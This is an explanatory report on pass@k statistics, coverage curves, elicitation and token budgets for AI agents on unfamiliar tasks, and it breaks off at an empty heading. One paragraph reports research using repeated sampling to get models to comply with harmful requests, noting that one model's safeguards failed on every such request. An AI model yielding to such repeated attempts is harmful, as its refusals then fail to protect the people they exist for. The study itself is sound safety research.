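# Whether repeated attempts and more inference-time compute let AI agents master tasks unlike their training data

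## The question and its terms

Inference-time compute is the computation an AI model uses after training, while working on a task. People measure it in dollars, hours or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. More of it often improves results, because an agent that can try again or think longer solves problems it would otherwise miss. It is less clear whether this still holds for tasks unlike anything in the training data. For example, if an agent does badly at a board game that barely appeared in its training data, would it do well if it could play ten, thirty or a thousand times?

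Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, concluded in its July 2026 report *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* that more inference compute does not overcome every deficit. Results from later models have complicated that conclusion. Epoch AI's running page on the same benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, records that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, played above the human median, and that by October several models had made some gains from practice.

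### What an agent consists of

The models in question are large language models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, set during training. A model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and English prose runs to roughly four tokens for every three words. The parameters don't change in ordinary use. A model therefore starts its tenth playthrough of a game with the same parameters it had at the first, whereas a person's brain would have changed along the way. Anything the model has learned from the earlier playthroughs must be in its input text.

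A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. For the leading models of 2026, this is around a million tokens, which an agent can use up while playing a game.

An agent is a model that acts in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model the state of the game, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries out the action and sends back the result. The harness also determines which tools the model has. In Epoch AI's experiments, these include a card lookup, the rulebook and a directory where the agent can keep notes.

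In the usual agent design, described in The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, the software adds each observation and tool call to the next prompt, until the history exceeds the context window or the model's attention to it weakens. The common remedy is compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction could lose details such as why a fix had failed or how a component worked. In a game, compaction may lose the only useful lesson from the last playthrough. OpenAI's newer method for its coding agent, Codex, keeps notes across context windows and lets the agent search earlier windows.

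### Three ways to spend a million tokens

In a hypothetical card game named Harbour, the player runs a small shipping firm for twelve rounds and can score up to 20 points. Late in the game a storm sinks every uninsured ship, and the rulebook mentions insurance only in a table of prices. One playthrough takes an agent fifty turns at about 2,000 tokens each, or 100,000 in all, and the agent usually scores 6. Its owner can use a million tokens.

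**Independent attempts.** An attempt is one complete try at a task, such as one playthrough of a game. The owner runs ten playthroughs, each starting with the same rulebook and an empty memory. In one, the agent happens to insure its ships and scores 13, and the owner keeps that result. Keeping the best result from k attempts is called best-of-k. (For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the matching figure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.) The agent has learned nothing from the attempts, so an eleventh playthrough would most likely score 6 again. The method also needs a checker to judge the attempts. Harbour's score serves as one, but plenty of useful work has no checker.

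In **one longer attempt**, the agent plays once and spends 20,000 tokens on each turn instead of 2,000. It can go through the price table, consider what insurance is for, and count the storm cards. It cannot recover a ship that has already sunk, so in a game like this the extra tokens allow more deliberation and little else. An agent can do more with a longer attempt when the work allows revision. For example, a programming agent can run its code, see it fail and fix it. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, let agents work for up to twelve hours on each of 134 tasks. Average performance rose with time, but the gains got smaller.

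**Successive attempts that pass on lessons.** The agent plays ten games at 90,000 tokens each and uses the remaining tokens to write notes to itself. After losing three ships in round nine of the first game, it notes that storms come late and that insurance is cheap, and it buys insurance in the second game. But a lesson may not carry over, because the agent may blame the loss on the wrong cause, record what happened instead of a general rule, or read a good note and then play as it did before.

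When attempts are independent, the best score rises with the number of attempts, even if the typical score does not. A rise in the typical score from the first playthrough to the tenth counts as evidence of learning only when the attempts are successive.

Experiments mix these methods. Epoch AI's benchmark passes notes from each playthrough to the next and then counts the better of the last two, so its score combines learning with best-of-k selection, where k is 2. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a coarser distinction between one long serial attempt and several shorter parallel ones.

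Experiments with equal token counts can also have different bills. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra's price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If the agent wrote all of its million tokens, they would cost $50. But the harness usually resends the history at every turn. That history averages about 50,000 tokens over a fifty-turn Harbour playthrough, so the model rereads about 25 million tokens in ten playthroughs. With the provider's 90 per cent discount for text it has already stored, this adds about $25. Two experiments that both report "a million tokens" may therefore have involved quite different amounts of work, depending on whether the count includes what the model reread.

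### How unfamiliar is unfamiliar?

A task is out of distribution when its rules or the skills it requires differ from what the model encountered in training. The difference is a matter of degree. It is small when the task is a new instance of a known one, such as a familiar card game with a hand that nobody may have held before. It is larger when the task combines known skills in a new way, such as a game that requires both deck-building and route planning when the model has only seen them separately.

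Tasks with new rules are further from the training data, especially when habits from familiar tasks mislead the agent. In Earthborne Rangers, the game that Epoch AI chose, damage removes cards from the player's deck, which is both the supply of cards and the game's clock. This is still a variation on something many games share, and the agent can read most of the rules in a rulebook. The puzzle games in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come with no explicit instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and what counts as winning by acting.

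Outsiders can seldom tell where a task falls on this scale for a given model. Developers keep their training data secret, and Epoch AI says the boundaries of that data have become harder to identify as companies put billions of dollars' worth of data into training. Researchers therefore pick games with little useful advice online, but developers can also buy or generate private practice material, and they have a reason to do so once a game becomes a benchmark. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that focused training would raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and infers that companies probably had not made this a priority. That inference is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

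Two related games offer a partial test. Slay the Spire, a deck-building video game, is nearly a decade old, and models have learned a lot about it; its sequel appeared in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that Astra won 35 per cent of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting and 17 per cent at the original's. Memory of the original's details therefore probably does not fully explain Astra's results. However, the comparison is loose, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and the sequel borrows so much from the original that it is closer to "new combination" than to "new rules".

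If people call a task out of distribution because models fail at it, the claim that compute does not help on such tasks becomes true by definition. Epoch AI avoided this circularity by choosing its game because it was obscure. But when a new model succeeds, its success could equally reflect a better general ability to learn or extra training on similar games.

### Deficit, budget or elicitation

If the agent still scores 6 at Harbour after all ten playthroughs, it may lack the ability to do better, it may have run out of tokens, or its owner may have set it up badly. Each explanation implies a different result when someone changes the conditions.

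If the budget was too small, more tokens alone should raise the score. A clear example is AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated network for practising cyberattacks that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model the institute tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, which a reader could easily have mistaken for inability. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the result is a lower bound on the model's ability. A plateau is evidence against the budget explanation, but it does not show which of the other two is correct.

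Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools and settings that people use to bring out what a model can do. If poor elicitation is limiting a model's score, a better harness or clearer instructions should raise it even if the budget stays the same or shrinks. ARC Prize tested Astra on the same set of puzzle games with two harnesses. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent, at a cost of about $26,000. With the other, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, it reached 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. Since the higher score cost less, a shortage of compute cannot explain the lower one.

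That is an extreme case. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. No single setting suits every model, either. When Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the context window's limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points better with the earlier compaction and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse.

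A capability deficit is a failure that remains when the model has an adequate budget, tools and instructions. Improving any of these should barely reduce it, and only further training or a different model should fix it. Researchers can test for one by giving an agent the winning strategy. An agent that then plays well had only failed to find the strategy, while one that still plays badly also has trouble executing it. Epoch AI tried this in July 2026, and its strategy guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives out of a possible 21. A later guide with specific step-by-step instructions had a larger effect, so the first guide's small effect was due partly to the guide and partly to the models.

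No experiment shows a deficit directly. Researchers infer one by ruling out other explanations, and they may always have missed a better setup. Epoch AI acknowledged this about its own result. It had tried code execution and two commercial harnesses in a few informal experiments, without significant improvement, but said it might have missed a fairly simple method. Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, was more critical, judging that as a test of continual learning the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". It proposed, among other things, that the harness force agents to reorganise their notes at regular intervals.

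Epoch AI granted that the benchmark probably does not measure the upper limit of what models can learn, but declined that change because it considers keeping one's notes in order part of the ability it wants to measure. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the model and what counts as the harness. Someone who wants to know what a model does with minimal help will see muddled notes as a deficit in the model, while someone who wants to know what a determined user could get out of it will attribute them to poor elicitation.

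## Independent attempts and why their returns flatten

Independent attempts give an agent several chances to do well by luck. How much they help depends on how likely the agent is to succeed in one attempt.

### From one task to a hundred

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

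pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a success probability of p = 0.3 per attempt has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With p = 0.01, ten attempts give it just under a 10 per cent chance, and it needs 69 for an even chance. With p = 0, it never succeeds, however many attempts it makes.

p depends on the model, the prompt, the tools and the number of tokens allowed per attempt. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats p as a function of the token budget. A better harness changes p, so the old curve no longer applies.

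Researchers average pass@k over a set of tasks to get the coverage. This is the expected share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, assuming that a checker recognises every success. Suppose a set contains 100 tasks, and the agent has p = 0.3 on 40 of them, p = 0.01 on 30 and p = 0 on the other 30.

| Attempts per task | Solved of the 40 with p = 0.3 | Solved of the 30 with p = 0.01 | Solved of the 30 with p = 0 | Coverage |
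|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 12% |
| 10 | 38.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 42% |
| 100 | 40.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 70% |

If the agent makes every attempt on every task, going from 1 attempt to 10 takes about 31 attempts for each additional task solved. Going from 10 to 100 takes about 520, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes about 8,200. After that, coverage stays at 70 per cent. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts would have 41 unsolved tasks, of which 11 would be solved with more attempts and 30 never would be, and they could not tell from the results which were which.

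In practice nobody knows p. Researchers make n attempts at each task and count the c successes. They could put c/n into the formula in place of p, but for k above 1 this gives estimates that are too low on average. The usual estimator avoids the problem:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Each group is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the estimate is right on average. For example, if an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures. The estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent, whereas putting 0.2 into the original formula gives 67 per cent. The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, so it cannot estimate pass@20 from ten attempts.

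### Why fast progress on each task looks slow over the set

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. They let models that are small by today's standards, such as Llama 3, make up to 10,000 attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, solved 0.27 per cent of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57 per cent with 10,000. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, often rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts solved about as many new problems as the last.

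On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. If each attempt has a 0.3 probability of success, each further attempt removes 30 per cent of the remaining chance of failure. But Brown and colleagues found that failures across a whole set of problems fall much more slowly, close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by the same factor.

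In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed the difference to variation in task difficulty. After k attempts, an agent has almost certainly solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k and has probably failed those whose p is well below it. The share of tasks still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is exactly 1/(k + 1), so about 9 per cent of tasks remain unsolved after 10 attempts and about 1 per cent after 100. The chance of failing each task falls exponentially with k, but the easy tasks are soon solved, and the remaining failures come from tasks where that chance falls very slowly.

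By their theorem, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, then for large k the negative logarithm of coverage is proportional to k⁻ᵇ. When coverage is high, this is close to the share of unsolved tasks. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the results implies this density of very hard tasks. A smaller b means a larger share of very hard tasks and slower progress. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. At that rate, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about eight times as many attempts.

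Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on data from Pythia models solving mathematics problems and from repeated attempts to make AI models comply with harmful requests. In both, the curves for individual problems fell exponentially, while the average usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose safeguards failed on every harmful request within the attempts allowed. It had no large group of nearly impossible requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law, as the explanation predicts.

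A power law has no ceiling, while the example of 100 tasks stops at 70 per cent. Which is closer to reality depends on whether p is ever exactly zero. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so Brown and colleagues point out that unlimited attempts would eventually produce any answer. But a p of one in a trillion is effectively zero on any realistic budget. Many experiments also use a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, which can make p exactly zero.

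One early result comes close to testing unfamiliar tasks. Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, and none solved any. Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, solved 0.02 per cent of the same problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. Size does not explain the difference, since the largest Pythia has twelve billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia had seen less code in training but did not test this.

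### Where measured curves flatten

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open models of up to eight billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each of 181 school competition problems. They built the set to test whether reinforcement learning extends what models can do, and kept only problems that at least one of the models had failed in all 1,024 attempts. For nearly every model, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, levelling off somewhat towards the end. After all the attempts, OLMo-7B had left 158 problems unsolved and Qwen3-8B, the most successful model, had left 52, including 13 that no model solved.

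The average gain from each further 64 attempts shrank steadily, but this alone does not show that the models were nearing a ceiling. These gains would shrink even if every doubling of attempts were equally productive, because going from 64 attempts to 128 is a full doubling, while going from 960 to 1,024 is less than a tenth of one. The levelling off against the logarithm of k is better evidence of a ceiling, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe only "initial signs" of it.

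Using a stronger model made a much larger difference than making a thousand attempts. Before the final selection, the team gave o4-mini-high and GPT-5 mini two tries at each candidate problem and discarded those that neither solved, so a better model could solve any problem in the set in one or two attempts. The problems were also not especially hard for people. The team had GPT-5 rate their difficulty, and the median was 4 out of 10.

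Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider the solutions effectively out of distribution for the small models, although the topics are ordinary school mathematics. They infer this from the models' failures, which is circular, so MATH-Beyond cannot provide independent evidence that repeated attempts fail on unfamiliar tasks.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) varies familiarity more directly by testing addition and multiplication in unusual number bases. On four-digit multiplication in base 7, the model R1-7B scored zero with one attempt but solved 26 per cent of the problems at least once with 32. On eight-digit multiplication, some models' curves flattened after 8 to 16 attempts, while others were still improving at 32. A model that scores zero with one attempt at a task that looks unfamiliar can therefore still have some ability at it, though most of the base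 7 problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

Repeated attempts also help agents that take many steps. In *Blind Spots* (2026), each model made 32 independent attempts at command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, the small Tmax-9B rose from 55 per cent with one attempt to 84 per cent with 32, well above the 73 per cent that the much stronger GLM-5.2 reached with one attempt. But GLM-5.2 reached 92 per cent with 32 attempts, so the gap only shrank from 17.7 points to 8.0.

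Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a similar comparison. On the hardest tier of that mathematics benchmark, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38 per cent of the problems, matching the score of the more compute-intensive GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Spending a fixed budget

If a company has a thousand software faults to fix, the number it can fix for its money depends on how it divides attempts among them. If its agent keeps working on each fault until it succeeds, it will spend the rest of the budget on the first fault it can't fix. In the example of 100 tasks, 30 of which are impossible, an agent taking the tasks in random order would solve between two and three on average before getting stuck, however large the budget.

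Meir and colleagues studied an alternative called Reset-and-Discard, in which the agent works in rounds and attempts each unsolved task once per round. In the example, ten rounds would take about 720 attempts and solve 42 tasks. A thousand rounds would take about 33,000 attempts and solve all 70 solvable tasks, but 30,000 of those attempts would go to the impossible ones.

The method works because each failure is evidence that a task is hard. In the example, a first attempt at a task succeeds 12 per cent of the time. After ten failures on the same task, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is about 1 per cent, because most easy tasks would have been solved by then. Meir and colleagues proved that, when attempts are independent and nobody knows the difficulties in advance, moving on after every attempt is the best policy for any spread of difficulty. They also showed that when the power-law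 exponent is below 1, as it commonly is, working on each task until it is solved makes the number of solved tasks grow more slowly than the budget. With their method and a very large supply of tasks, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget.

On SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard reached the same coverage as working each task to completion, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Working each task to completion is a weak baseline, since most people would set some limit. For example, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems with a default limit of $300 each, which prevents one problem from using up the money for the others.

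Using more attempts from a cheaper model can also be cost-effective. Brown and colleagues found that, at 2024 prices, five attempts per problem by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. On CodeContests, however, the larger of two Llama models was almost always more cost-effective, because the smaller model's success rate per attempt was too low for extra attempts to make up the difference.

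In the experiments by Meir and colleagues, both methods ended at the same coverage, but Reset-and-Discard reached it sooner. Someone who wants an agent to master one particular game has no easier tasks to move on to, and can only run more attempts with the same success probability p.

### When attempts earn scores

When a game gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the gap between the best of k attempts and the average depends on how much the scores vary. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of 10 attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The gain grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of k.

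Suppose an agent's scores in a hypothetical game with a maximum of 21 points are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Its best score would be about 9 in 10 games, 11 in 100 games, 12.5 in 1,000 games, and just under 16 in a million games. A score of 20 is 7 standard deviations above the mean, and the agent would score that high about once in 800 billion games.

Raising the agent's average score helps far more than adding attempts. If the agent learned enough to average 8 instead of 6, its best score in 10 games would be about 11, the same as it could expect from 100 games with an average of 6.

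Real scores may not follow a normal distribution. They have a minimum and a maximum, and they may cluster when one decision matters a lot. In Harbour, the shipping game, an agent scores about 6 without insurance and about 13 with it. If it buys insurance in one game out of 20, ten games have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one insured game, and a hundred games have a chance of over 99 per cent. The best score therefore jumps to about 13 and then stops rising, because a higher score would require a different discovery. Someone who had seen only ten uninsured games would calculate a small standard deviation and conclude that 13 was out of reach. A normal distribution can also overestimate the chance of high scores. If every game contains the same fatal mistake, scores above a certain level may never occur.

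### What a run of failures proves

Thirty failures in a row don't show that an agent can't do a task. An agent with p = 0.05 would fail thirty times running about 21 per cent of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in a further hundred attempts. With p = 0.1, thirty straight failures happen about 4 per cent of the time. The usual convention is to reject values of p that would produce the result less than 5 per cent of the time, which leaves values up to about 0.1. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on p after n straight failures is 3/n. A thousand failures lower it to 0.003 and ten thousand to 0.0003, but no number of failures lowers it to zero.

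A list of failed tasks will include some that the agent can solve but was unlucky on. In the example, after 30 attempts at each of the 100 tasks, about 52 would have no success, and the agent could eventually solve 22 of those. Some tasks may also be on the list because the checker rejected a correct answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways in which automatic checking can mark a correct mathematical answer as wrong, such as reading only one of two valid values.

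Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a test of whether more attempts would solve problems that a model had failed. Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model another 100 times on each, for a total of 132 attempts per problem. GPT-5 still solved none of them. By the rule of thumb, p on each problem was probably below about 2.3 per cent. Epoch AI concluded only that not many of the unsolved problems could be solved with another hundred attempts, and a sample of ten supports no stronger conclusion. It also pooled the runs of all the models it had tested and judged that their combined coverage would probably level off below 70 per cent. That limit applied to the models of the time, since p for each problem depends on the model.

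### Predicting beyond the attempts made

Making 10,000 attempts at every task is expensive, so researchers would like to make a few dozen and extrapolate the coverage curve. This sometimes works. In *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Brown (2025) fitted a curve to a tenth of the attempts and predicted coverage at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 3.84 per cent.

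With less data, the prediction can go badly wrong. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain that the early part of a curve may mostly reflect moderately hard tasks, which the agent soon solves. The later part reflects the hardest tasks, so extending a line through the early part overestimates later success. They propose fitting a beta distribution, a smooth distribution of difficulty, to the number of successes on each task, and making more attempts at the hardest tasks. When tested against 10,000 attempts per problem, their predictions were at least as good as those of earlier methods. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* also uses a beta distribution, to predict pass@10, which takes little compute to check. Calibration brought its average predictions closer to the measured values at every token budget reported.

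These methods have to assume something about the tasks that the agent has not yet solved. Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of a million tasks, and half succeed. Every task might have p = 0.5, or half the tasks might have p = 1 and the rest p = 0. The results would look the same, but ten attempts per task would give coverage of 99.9 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Adding another million tasks would not distinguish the two cases, but a second attempt at each task would, because the two results would always agree if p were 0 or 1 and would agree only half the time if p were 0.5.

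Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved the general version for tasks drawn from a common pool. Making n attempts at each task reveals the average over the pool of p, of p², and so on up to pⁿ. Coverage at k attempts depends on the powers up to pᵏ. For any k larger than n, two different spreads of difficulty can therefore produce exactly the same pattern of results in n attempts and different coverage at k. More tasks make the known averages more precise, but only more attempts per task reveal new ones. (Some unusual patterns of results do settle the matter, so the ambiguity is typical and not universal.)

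They measured the ambiguity on data that Brown and colleagues had published. For Llama 3 8B on a set of mathematics problems, 16 attempts per problem were compatible with between 0.1 and 17 per cent of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The full data gave 6.7 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 6.6 and 6.8 per cent. These ranges leave out ordinary sampling error, which would widen them in a real experiment.

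On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama 3 70B had at least 85 times as many failures at 1,000 attempts as a fitted beta distribution predicted. The model had solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than 20 per cent of attempts. A smooth distribution fitted to 126 easy problems is likely to miss a single very hard one.

The usual curves also exclude any ceiling on coverage below 100 per cent. Under a beta distribution, every task has a p above zero, so predicted coverage approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase. The power law has the same limit. Neither can represent the 30 impossible tasks in the earlier example. Because eventual success is built into both curves, a forecast from either is not evidence that an agent will eventually solve an unfamiliar task.

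Kazdan and colleagues also exclude attempts that depend on earlier ones, such as when an agent repairs its program after reading an error message. If an agent learns, p changes from one attempt to the next, so a curve fitted to independent attempts cannot predict its results.

### Attempts that repeat the same mistake

Ten attempts at a task often contain far fewer than ten different ideas. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) points out that two models can have a similar pass@k even though one mostly produces near-copies of the same program and the other produces varied ones. *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction for this repetition. If the results of any two attempts have correlation ρ, k attempts are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise that number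 above ten.

Attempts that repeat the same error can still be statistically independent. If a model makes the same error in 99 attempts out of 100, each attempt may still be a fresh draw with success probability p = 0.01, in which case the formula for pass@k holds exactly. The repeated error is why p is low, and more varied sampling can help by making the successful alternative more likely.

The simplest way to vary the attempts is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, measured its effect on LLaDA, a model that drafts a whole text at once and refines it in steps. At temperature 0, all 16 attempts at a problem were the same, and the model solved 19.5 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval. At temperature 1, it solved 42.7 per cent in 16 attempts. At temperature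 2, it solved only 7.7 per cent because the added randomness ruined the programs.

They then tried a more selective method, which pushes each attempt away from the previous ones while the model is writing. One problem asked for every prefix of a piece of text, from shortest to longest. With ordinary sampling, the model kept repeating one faulty approach and failed all 16 attempts. With the new method, three attempts succeeded. By the rule of thumb, 16 failures are consistent with a p of almost 20 per cent, so they were not strong evidence that the model was unable to solve the problem. Across HumanEval at temperature 1, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 42.7 to 51.3 per cent, while running time increased by about 4 per cent. As before, pushing too hard made the results worse. Most agents run on models that write one token after another, so this method cannot be applied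 to them directly.

Variety helps most when a single unusual choice separates failure from success, as in the prefix problem or buying insurance in Harbour, and less when success requires several such choices. If a game requires five unusual decisions and the agent makes each with probability 0.1, then p is one in 100,000. Doubling all five probabilities raises p 32-fold, to about one in 3,000, but the agent still needs about 2,200 games for an even chance of winning at least one. If the agent cannot make one of the five decisions, varying the other four leaves p at zero.

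## Longer attempts and larger token budgets

If an agent must get five unusual decisions right at once, each with probability 0.1, one fresh attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If the five are parts of a program that the agent can test separately, it can keep the parts that work and rewrite the others. It then needs about ten tries per part, or fifty in all.

This saving requires the agent to find out which parts work. If it learns only that the whole program failed, it has to guess all five parts again. The agent must also be able to revise its work, which a single playthrough of Harbour does not allow.

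### Long tasks need many tokens

A longer attempt also lets an agent finish work that doesn't fit into a short one. AISI compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens agents need for them, using 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. For each task, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any model. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, which excludes tasks that no agent solved.

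A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's suite of short hacking exercises, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

The token limit also changes estimates of how capable the models are. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds four times out of five. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster. It steepened the fitted trend in horizons across models released over the preceding year by about 60 per cent, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

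### The same models at larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's work beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks with one simple harness. The harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at every task. The harness reported whether each answer was right in five of those attempts, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other five.

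The table compares the highest limit in common use for each benchmark with the limit in this study. The last column converts the gain to a common scale because the budget could be raised much further on some benchmarks than on others.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
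| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

These figures are averages over six models that differed widely. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve public problems, which newer models may have seen in training. The usual token limits for the two software benchmarks are estimates, because other evaluators limit time or turns instead.

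AISI's summary of this research gives a much larger gain for software, about 25 per cent, but doesn't say whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. The two figures cover different ranges of token budgets. AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, while McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the range that evaluators already use, which is 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement comes at smaller budgets. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, so the 1.3-point gain is small mostly because the budget grew so little.

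On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger barely raised them. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the AI grader may not detect further improvement, or that the harness may not suit the task. The models also had no tools and nothing to test their answers against. AISI likewise found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work.

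Newer models generally did more with the largest budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. By that measure, newer models had more tasks within reach on all five benchmarks and on the hacking exercises, and they solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. They did not always need fewer tokens. Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

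### Being told that an answer is wrong

In this study, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submitted answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The scores therefore include some best-of-k selection within each attempt. From the first submission to the last, the share of successful attempts rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

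Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. A correct answer counted with or without feedback, so feedback helped by keeping the models searching after a wrong answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

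The gain on Humanity's Last Exam would be hard to get in practice, because anyone who could mark an expert question reliably would usually know the answer already. In programming, tests can check the answers instead. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

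### Twelve hours on one task

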